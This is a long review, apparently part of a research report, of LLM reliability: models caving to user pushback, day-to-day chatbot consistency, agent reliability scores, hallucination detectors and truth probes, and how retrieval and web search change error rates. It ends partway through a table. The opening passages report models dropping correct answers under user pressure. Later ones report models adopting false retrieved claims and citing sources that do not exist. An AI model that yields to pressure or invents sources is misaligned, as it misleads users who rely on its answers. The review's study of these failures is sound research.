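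Objecting to a model's answers does more harm than good if the user doesn't know the right answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At these rates, objecting to every answer would raise accuracy only if less than about a quarter of the original answers were correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that challenges with no new information led models to abandon correct answers without correcting wrong ones.

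A model that gives way under pressure may still have the correct answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that in the most common failure among strong reasoning models, the written reasoning stayed correct but the final answer changed to a wrong one. In the honesty survey's terms, this looks like a failure of self-expression.

*SPINE* (2026), which pressures models over many turns, found that they resisted unethical requests better than false premises. This may be because, as the paper argues, developers train models to refuse harmful content but not to defend a correct fact against a persistent user.

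It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the claim coming from the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes one wrong claim to different sources to test whether any claim in the prompt would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues' results with simulated peers suggest that at least some of the effect does not depend on the user.

### The same questions every day

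Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested consistency over time. It asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July 2026. The topics ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency. They define consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

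Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes its results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on some of the more sensitive questions. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. More often, they gave outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout the country.

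TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, gives examples. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days, when the women's team won the European Championship, and 2022 on others. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August, so its figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August.

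Facts can change during a ten-week test, so a good chatbot sometimes has to change its answer. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. A chatbot that named Starmer every day would have been consistent throughout the test but wrong after Burnham took over. A changed answer can also correct an earlier error. In an earlier trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, and some of the chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing the charity's articles.

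A daily test of this kind can't easily show why an answer changed. The cause might be chance, different search results or an update to the model.

### Do capability and reliability rise together?

Consistency matters more when a model acts as an agent, for example by issuing refunds, because a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA (general research with web browsing and files) and τ-bench (customer service). They ran each task five times and also reworded the instructions and simulated technical faults.

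The paper's reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. The paper reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. It concludes that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The figures on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the study, suggest a closer relationship between accuracy and reliability. The agents rank in much the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (calculated from the published scores). One exception is an agent with 27.6% accuracy that scores 0.76 for reliability, ahead of one with 52.8% accuracy that scores 0.73. Accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but the scales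 differ, so the narrower range doesn't by itself show that reliability lags behind.

Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the reliability gap between the top and bottom agents, and it partly depends on accuracy. For example, an agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

Outcome consistency follows accuracy less closely. An agent with 79.0% accuracy scores 0.87 on consistency, and one with 50.3% scores 0.55. But the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time.

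Results for the newest models are inconclusive. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton University has also corrected its consistency formula, after readers noticed that the original scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same result.

Khanal and colleagues studied the effect of longer tasks by running ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. They report that rankings by capability and by reliability diverged as the tasks got longer. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, while on document tasks it barely changed. However, this score gives partial credit for the steps an agent completes, so it may have dropped only because long software tasks are harder, not because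 the agents became less consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but current agents are far from that point. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ as the steady and erratic models do. A company can avoid giving the steady agent the tasks it is known to fail, but it can't predict which tasks the erratic one will fail, so someone would need to check all its work.

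## Detecting errors from a model's confidence and internal states

Without some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, someone has to check them all. Researchers have developed dozens of detectors that turn a signal from the model into a score, without consulting any outside source. A high score marks an answer as probably wrong. The uncertainty survey by Shorinwa and colleagues sorts these methods by the signal they use: token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement in meaning among several answers, and the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

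The signals require different levels of access to the model. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with more than 30 detection methods and sorts them partly by the access they need. Anyone can ask a model how confident it is or ask it the same question ten times. Token probabilities are available only if the developer releases them, and activations only to someone who runs the model. Yaldiz and colleagues could therefore test activation methods on Llama 3 8B but not on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

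### Ranking and calibration

Most papers report a detector's AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.5, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give right answers higher error scores than wrong ones.

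Expected calibration error (ECE) measures something else, namely whether the numbers can be read as probabilities. The tester sorts N answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. Zero is the best possible value.

A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that a model gets half of its answers right:

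| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Detector B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

Detector A separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its 90% is misleading because every answer with that score is wrong. With some labelled answers, a tester can correct this by learning to convert 99% to 100% and 90% to 0%, and the library by Yaldiz and colleagues includes tools for such conversions. Detector B is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check, and no conversion can help because it gives every answer the same score.

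In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that read activations and found several cases in which adding example questions to the prompt improved the ranking but worsened the calibration. They suspect that the detectors became overconfident.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. Perplexity summarises it for an answer of n tokens:

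perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a perplexity of about 1.4, and a model that was certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1.

However, this number also reflects uncertainty about wording. A model may give the year 1998 a high probability but divide that probability between "Google was founded in 1998" and "The company dates from 1998", which makes either sentence look less certain than it should.

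Results with perplexity vary widely between models. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA for Gemma 2 2B but only 0.52 to 0.55 for Llama 2 7B Chat and two Qwen3 models. The Gemma model appears to be the base version, while the other three are post-trained. That would fit OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning, though four models are too few to establish that post-training explains the difference.

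A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In another method, called P(True), the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and reads off the probability of "true" as the next word. In tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, neither method was consistently better. For GPT-4o-mini, the stated percentage gave an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia and 0.65 on school mathematics, while P(True) gave 0.77 on trivia and 0.83 on mathematics. A badly overconfident model can still score well if it states higher percentages when it is right than when it is wrong, such as 95% and 90%, but a percentage that is always 100% gives no information about which answers are right.

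### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, is based on the idea that a model's made-up claims vary more from answer to answer than the facts it has learned. To check an answer, the tester has the model answer the same question again, say ten times, with some randomness. An entailment model then estimates the probability that each sentence of the original answer contradicts each new answer. A sentence's error score is the average of its ten probabilities. If the original answer gives 2001 as Google's founding year and eight of the ten new answers give 1998, the score will be around 0.8. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works on any chatbot.

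Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, scores the question instead of a particular sentence:

1. Have the model answer the question several times, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, so differences in wording drop out.
3. Let p_c be the share of answers in group c, and compute H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

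Suppose that ten answers fall into three groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80

in units called nats, which come from using the natural logarithm. Some other cases give a sense of the scale:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Entropy rises with the number of rival meanings as well as with how evenly the answers divide. An even split between two meanings therefore scores lower than a split of 7, 2 and 1, although the model is less committed to any one answer in the even split. Another version weights each group by the token probabilities, which is why Yaldiz and colleagues list the method as needing access to them.

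Semantic entropy measures only how much the answers disagree. It is 0.80 whether the group of seven answers is correct or the group of two is. Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the method misses any error that a model makes consistently.

Both methods take about ten times as much computation as answering once. Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to long answers, because two biographies, for example, hardly ever imply each other in full. Yaldiz and colleagues handle this by splitting the answer into claims. For each claim, they write a question that it would answer and apply the detector to that question.

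The next table compares AUROCs from their experiments. Unlike the other methods, LARS and SAPLMA require training on answers labelled right or wrong. LARS learns from token probabilities and SAPLMA from activations.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Mathematics | Biographies | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
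| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| LARS | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – | – | – |

On trivia and mathematics, the trained methods clearly beat the untrained ones for Llama, but for GPT-4o-mini LARS is barely ahead of the best untrained method in the table. On biographies, where all the methods are mediocre, the trained ones do worse than stated confidence for both models. The labels may be part of the reason. For biographies, the library takes them from SAFE, the Google-based checker, which rejects some true claims, so a detector that correctly accepts one of those claims is scored as wrong.

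### Have detectors improved?

New detectors are usually reported to outperform earlier ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) argues that much of this improvement comes from how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, and count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3 against the reference answer.

This penalises length. If the reference is the single word "1998" and the model replies with a correct 20-word sentence, one word in 20 matches. Combining that 5% with the 100% of the reference that the reply covers gives an overlap score of about 0.10, so the correct reply counts as a hallucination. A detector that merely flags long answers will then appear to detect errors. In one experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral 7B's answers four times raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

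The paper reran several detectors on three sets of questions, first with ROUGE labels and then with labels from a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE → judge | Mistral 7B: ROUGE → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
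| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |

EigenScore, which measures how much the activations vary across several answers, beats semantic entropy on both models when ROUGE is used to label the answers, but loses to it on both when the judge is used. The choice of labels can therefore change which method appears better. EigenScore also correlates strongly with answer length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), which suggests that its advantage under ROUGE came from length.

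However, the inflation is far from uniform. On Llama, three of these four detectors did slightly better with the judge's labels. Perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one set of questions. The paper gives this as a drop of 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure, but dividing by the starting figure, as is usual, gives 31%.

The evidence against ROUGE itself is also somewhat selective. Three people checked 200 answers, and the judge's ratings matched theirs far more closely than ROUGE's did (chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 versus 0.14). But the 200 answers were chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, which makes a poor metric look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

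A second claim is that simple measures of length rival sophisticated detectors. When the prompt included five examples, the average length of a model's sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. EigenScore reached 0.75 and 0.69, and semantic entropy 0.77 and 0.73. Length thus rivals some detectors, but semantic entropy is still slightly better on average. Length may work partly because the paper counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have reliable information about that" is much longer than a name or a date.

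Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a different source of inflated scores. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On HaluEval, one of the four, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model. Their own detector scored 0.96 on this form of HaluEval and 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

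They conclude that most established detectors perform near chance under controlled conditions, and that the only consistent exception is classifiers trained on activations, with an AUROC of 0.91 on a mixed set of questions called HaluBench. This overstates the evidence. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, but their results table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. The word comparison, which should be useless on HaluBench, scored 0.77 there, so even the 0.91 may partly reflect the wording of the answers. RAGTruth's expert labels also predate Llama 3.3, the main model in the study, so they must belong to answers that other models wrote. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy measure how unsure a model is of its own answers, so testing them on other models' answers is hardly fair. Still, the finding about HaluEval needs little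 interpretation and is a good reason to distrust near-perfect scores on datasets built in that way.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for training detectors on labelled errors. It proves that if a detector is given only correct statements, even an ever-growing number of them, and can query the model without limit, deciding whether the model hallucinates is as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples of its sentences. That problem has long been known to be unsolvable in many cases. The task becomes possible if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. The result concerns what a detector can guarantee in the long run about a model as a whole, so it doesn't rule out methods such as semantic entropy, which need no labels and catch some errors without any guarantee.

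### Which errors do detectors catch?

A single AUROC treats all errors alike. Kim and colleagues broke the results down by type of error, using the three labels described earlier: confabulations, which stay wrong and confident under every rephrasing; semantic illusions, which some rephrasing corrects; and expressed uncertainty. They re-evaluated 14 detection and correction methods from 2021 to 2025 on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and asked the researchers behind the methods to run the experiments, which should have prevented mistakes in the implementation. Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table gives their average results:

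| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions: average error score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Answer-only instructions: missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| "I don't know" also allowed: average error score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| "I don't know" also allowed: missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to openly uncertain answers, where they are least useful because the reader can already see the doubt. When the labelling included an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed about half of the remaining confabulations. Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot, which is plausible because a model that asserts a falsehood under every condition shows no outward doubt for a detector to pick up.

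With "I don't know" allowed, confabulations made up only 4% of errors and semantic illusions 64%. Of every 100 errors, the detectors therefore missed about 2 confabulations and 23 semantic illusions. Confabulations were a small share of the undetected errors, even though the detectors missed 50% of them on average. In the run with answer-only instructions, openly uncertain cases were only 2% of errors, so the 0.61 rests on few examples. The seven methods also differed widely. The 50% figure has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so some detectors must have missed far fewer confabulations than others.

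Another problem is that Kim and colleagues label questions rather than individual answers. A question can count as expressed uncertainty even though the model answered the original wording, the only one the detectors saw, with a confident falsehood. Kim and colleagues count a high score in this column as a failure, even when the detector correctly flagged such an answer.

They also compared detectors by what each one reads. Those that read the model's words did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on confabulations. Those that read activations did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions, which suggests that the model's internal states may contain signs of error that its words do not. However, each group had only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, are also small by the standards of late 2026, and the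 labels depend on which paraphrases the tester tries.

### Training a truth probe

Lamba and colleagues observe that most detection methods check a model's output without diagnosing the internal mechanism behind an error. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true.

To train one, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" (true) and "The city of Riga is in Ecuador" (false). The model reads each statement, and the researcher records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.3 70B this gives a list of 8,192 numbers, h. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number by a learned weight, add the results and convert the sum to a probability:

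P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + β)))

Training adjusts the weights, θ, and the constant, β, until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. An even simpler probe skips training and sets θ to the average activations of the true statements minus the average of the false ones. In either case, θ is a direction in a space with 8,192 dimensions, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. The choice of layer also matters, and Bao and colleagues pick the one where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is layer 12.

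A probe has so many numbers to work with that it might find a pattern in almost anything. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Their four types of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the real model. So the probes were detecting something the model had acquired in training, but the test doesn't show whether that something is truth.

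### A direction for truth?

Early results were encouraging. Burns and colleagues (2022) showed how to find a truth-related pattern in a model's activations without labels. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads activations to predict whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a linear probe was enough to detect truth, and that the truth direction appeared in the early to middle layers. If models have such a direction, a probe could expose an error that the model states with complete confidence.

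Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) objected that such probes failed on negated statements. This is a serious objection because the failure suggests that the probes may be detecting something that only correlates with truth. A probe trained on "Riga is in Latvia" might only have learned to associate Riga with Latvia. It would then wrongly classify "Riga is not in Latvia" as true, because that statement contains the same two names.

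Bao and colleagues replied that the fault lies mostly in the models. Using eight Llama models, they trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. The type of probe hardly mattered with the stronger models. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" (less well with "or" on some topics) and on exam and trivia questions.

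The trend with capability was measured against a low bar, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. A practical test in the same paper gives a better idea of the probes' usefulness. Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions with 55.3% accuracy. A probe accepted 80.3% of its answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. That is a real improvement for almost no extra computation, but more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

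Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reach a more negative conclusion about the usual probes. They argue that a model may treat a statement as true, false or neither, because it may have no information about the statement. To test the third case, they used sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Even when allowed to abstain, these probes often confidently classified such sentences as true or false. The probes also transferred poorly between three subjects (the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words). In some settings, asking the model directly worked better.

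| | Bao and colleagues | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight Llama models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 16 open models from four families, about 3 to 14 billion |
| Possible verdicts | True, false | True, false, neither |
| Main test of transfer | From plain to negated statements on the same topic, and from statements to questions | From one subject to another |
| Standard | Better than chance | How closely the verdicts match the labels |
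| Result | Good transfer in capable models | Poor transfer for the usual probes, better for a new one |

The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The standard for a good result differs between them, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would be a success in one but a disappointment in the other. The second study also doesn't include the 70-billion-parameter models that gave Bao and colleagues their best results, so it can't show whether transfer improves with capability. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on this question are mixed, since probes tended to do better on larger models on TruthfulQA but size made no difference on HaluBench.

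Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame the older probes' failures on three assumptions: that true and false are opposite ends of one line, that human labels match what the model knows, and that the last token holds the signal. They do not conclude that models lack a signal for truth. Their own probe examines every token and learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It transferred better between subjects than the other probes. Its "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite and, by one measure, spanned 1.93 dimensions, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 is the maximum. This is evidence against a single truth direction, at least in models of this size.

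The new probe could learn to recognise strange spelling instead of a gap in the model's knowledge, because invented names such as "Staakess" look odd as well as being unknown. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that the sentences with invented names need further validation, and suggest testing with events that happened after a model's training.

Their second assumption matters for using probes as lie detectors. If a model has learned the wrong year for the founding of Google, a probe that accurately read what the model represents as true would classify that year as correct. Training a probe on human labels steers it towards the facts instead, but this can only work where the activations contain some information about those facts. Bao and colleagues likewise suspect that their probes detect a mixture of objective truth and what people commonly believe.

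### Using a detector on unfamiliar questions

Poor transfer is a practical problem because users rarely ask the questions on which someone trained the detector. Yao and colleagues measured the cost by testing probes on biomedical questions after training them only on general knowledge. They also propose a remedy. The activations for an answer partly reflect the subject of the question, which changes from one field to the next. They therefore subtract the part that lies in the same direction as the question's activations:

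v = h_A − ((h_A·h_Q) / |h_Q|²) × h_Q

where h_A and h_Q are the activations at the end of the answer and of the question, and train the probe on the remainder, v. The table gives AUROCs on the biomedical questions. SINdex, in the last column, is a variant of semantic entropy that compares ten answers and needs no labelled examples.

| Model | SAPLMA, trained on biomedical questions | SAPLMA, trained on other subjects | New probe, trained on other subjects | SINdex |
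|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.814 |

SAPLMA's performance falls most of the way to chance when the subject changes, and the new probe recovers most of the loss. Yao and colleagues emphasise the new probe's lead over other probes, but comparing ten answers beat it on all four models, if only barely on the smallest. Comparing answers also matched or came close to SAPLMA with biomedical training. The method needs no labels, so these results are hard to reconcile with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's claim that methods without labels perform near chance. All the figures come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

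The choice between the two approaches depends partly on computation. The new probe adds less than 2% to the computation needed to generate an answer, while SINdex needs ten answers to judge one. A probe suits a developer who handles one kind of question and has labelled examples. Sampling may be better for someone with unpredictable questions, at least where errors are serious enough to justify the extra computation. People who use a commercial model through its website can't use a probe because they can't see the model's activations, but they can ask the question again in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes.

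## Reducing errors with retrieval and web search

Asking a model the same question again can expose an unstable answer but can't supply a fact the model never learned. Nearly all the surveys agree that it helps to give the model evidence to answer from. Researchers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation when software fetches passages before the model writes, and web search when the model sends out queries itself.

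Search greatly improves accuracy on short questions. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA correctly without it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. Some of the questions are faulty, so these scores leave hardly any room for improvement.

Web search reduces errors less in long answers than in short ones. In Fan and colleagues' tests on law, research and medicine, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to support about 30% of its claims with the sources it cited, even with web search. A long answer may need dozens of facts instead of the single fact, often from one page, that a short question needs, and the search for each one can go wrong at several points.

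### From query to citation

To check the chatbots' citations, Fan and colleagues built an automatic judge that searches the web. It works much as a chatbot with search does:

1. Query: a language model reads the claim and writes a search query.
2. Search: a service returns five Google results, each with a short extract.
3. Selection: the model picks a few sources to open, typically up to two web pages and a PDF. Software cuts their text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
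4. Reading: the model compares the claim with these blocks. If it needs more evidence, it can write another query, for up to five rounds of searching.
5. Citation: a chatbot would now write its answer and attach a source to each statement. The judge gives a verdict instead.

To select blocks, the software converts the claim and each block into lists of numbers, q and d, that represent their meaning. The usual measure of relevance is the cosine of the angle between them:

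similarity = (q·d) / (|q| |d|)

A high similarity score means that two texts are about similar things, not that one answers the other. A paragraph on Google's early offices may score highly for a question about when Google was founded without mentioning the year.

A model that is confident in a false answer may not search for evidence, and a query that contains a mistaken premise tends to bring up pages that share it. The search may also miss evidence that is behind a paywall or not online.

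Web search may also return pages that disagree. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which web search gives conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, models such as GPT-4.1 are almost never right. We can infer little about ordinary searches from this result, since the questions were chosen because such models fail them. But it shows that a near-perfect score on SimpleQA with search depends on the web giving a clear answer.

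Even when the search returns the right page, the selection step can miss the relevant sentence. SAFE made this kind of mistake about Antonio Gasalla's plays. Fan and colleagues' judge opens the full text to avoid such errors, but it can still discard the relevant sentence when it cuts the text to 1,500 words.

Good passages don't guarantee a faithful answer either. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues report that models given relevant passages still frequently add unsupported statements or contradict the text. They work on a leaderboard at the company Vectara that has tracked such errors since 2023. Finally, a model may cite a real source for a sentence that the source doesn't support. Readers are unlikely to notice this unless they read the source.

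### Missing evidence and false evidence

When a model with retrieval gives a wrong answer, either the passages didn't contain the answer or the model failed to use them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by labelling whether each set of passages has enough information to answer the question.

Large models of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the passages were sufficient. When they weren't, these models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even with sufficient passages. Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Text on the right subject seems to make a model more likely to answer, whether or not it contains the answer.

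Retrieving a relevant but inadequate page can be worse than retrieving nothing, at least for a model that would otherwise have said "I don't know". This complicates the surveys' agreement that evidence reduces errors. To reduce these errors, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence and had the model abstain when the two together suggested an error. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, a useful gain that leaves most of the problem unsolved.

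Models have more trouble with a retrieved page that is false than with one that is inadequate. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six leading models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Each question came with a text in which the answer had been altered, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The models replaced their own correct answers with the false ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was far from the truth or when they had been confident in their original answer.

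How much a model should trust retrieved text depends on how reliable the source is and how likely the fact is to have changed, and the model has to judge both. Users often search because the model's knowledge is out of date. When DeepSeek gave an outdated name for the prime minister, for example, deferring to a current news page would have corrected the error. But a model that always deferred to retrieved text would also accept false pages, and one that always relied on memory would reject those but keep its outdated answers.

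What a model learned in training also influences which evidence it accepts. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned. But when the evidence included passages on both sides, they tended to favour the passages that agreed with what they had learned. A model that has learned something false may therefore retrieve the correction and still repeat the error.

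### HalluHard: does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research products. The research questions are based on abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them well known (more than 1,000 citations) and half obscure (5 to 30). In a typical medical question, the model has to discuss the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, according to authoritative guidelines.

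After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The judge then checks up to five claims from each answer and counts a claim as hallucinated if it has a reference error or a content error. A reference error means that the cited source doesn't exist or that its details are wrong. A content error means that the source doesn't support the claim. In Fan and colleagues' example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when the designers required answers that don't change.

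Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks instead for invented packages and for invented functions in real packages. The whole answer counts as hallucinated if it contains one such error.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the other three fields, so the results come from 500 conversations per model, not 950. They tested two models both with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates without search and then with it:

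| Field | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

The average is hard to interpret because it mixes percentages of claims with percentages of whole programming answers. The results by field are more informative. Search helped both models a great deal in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law, and Opus did slightly worse with it in programming. With about 600 programming answers and at most 1,500 legal claims per test, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, so they are better read as no improvement than as evidence of harm.

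A model without search has to cite papers and guidelines from memory, and a true statement with the wrong source attached counts as a hallucination. So the 84% rate without search doesn't mean that 84% of what Opus wrote about research was false. Part of the fall to 29.6% with search must come from better citations for claims that were already correct.

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output that neither the model's learned knowledge nor the supplied documents support, and say that retrieval errors should be kept separate. But their measure can't be used to separate the two. If a search tool fails to open a PDF and the model guesses at the contents, the unsupported claim still counts against the model.

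For the research questions, they also report the two kinds of error separately. On Opus, search cut reference errors from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding falls were from 28.1% to 6.4% and from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many claims have both errors, so the figures overlap. Subtracting the reference errors from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

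| Research claims | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrongly described | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
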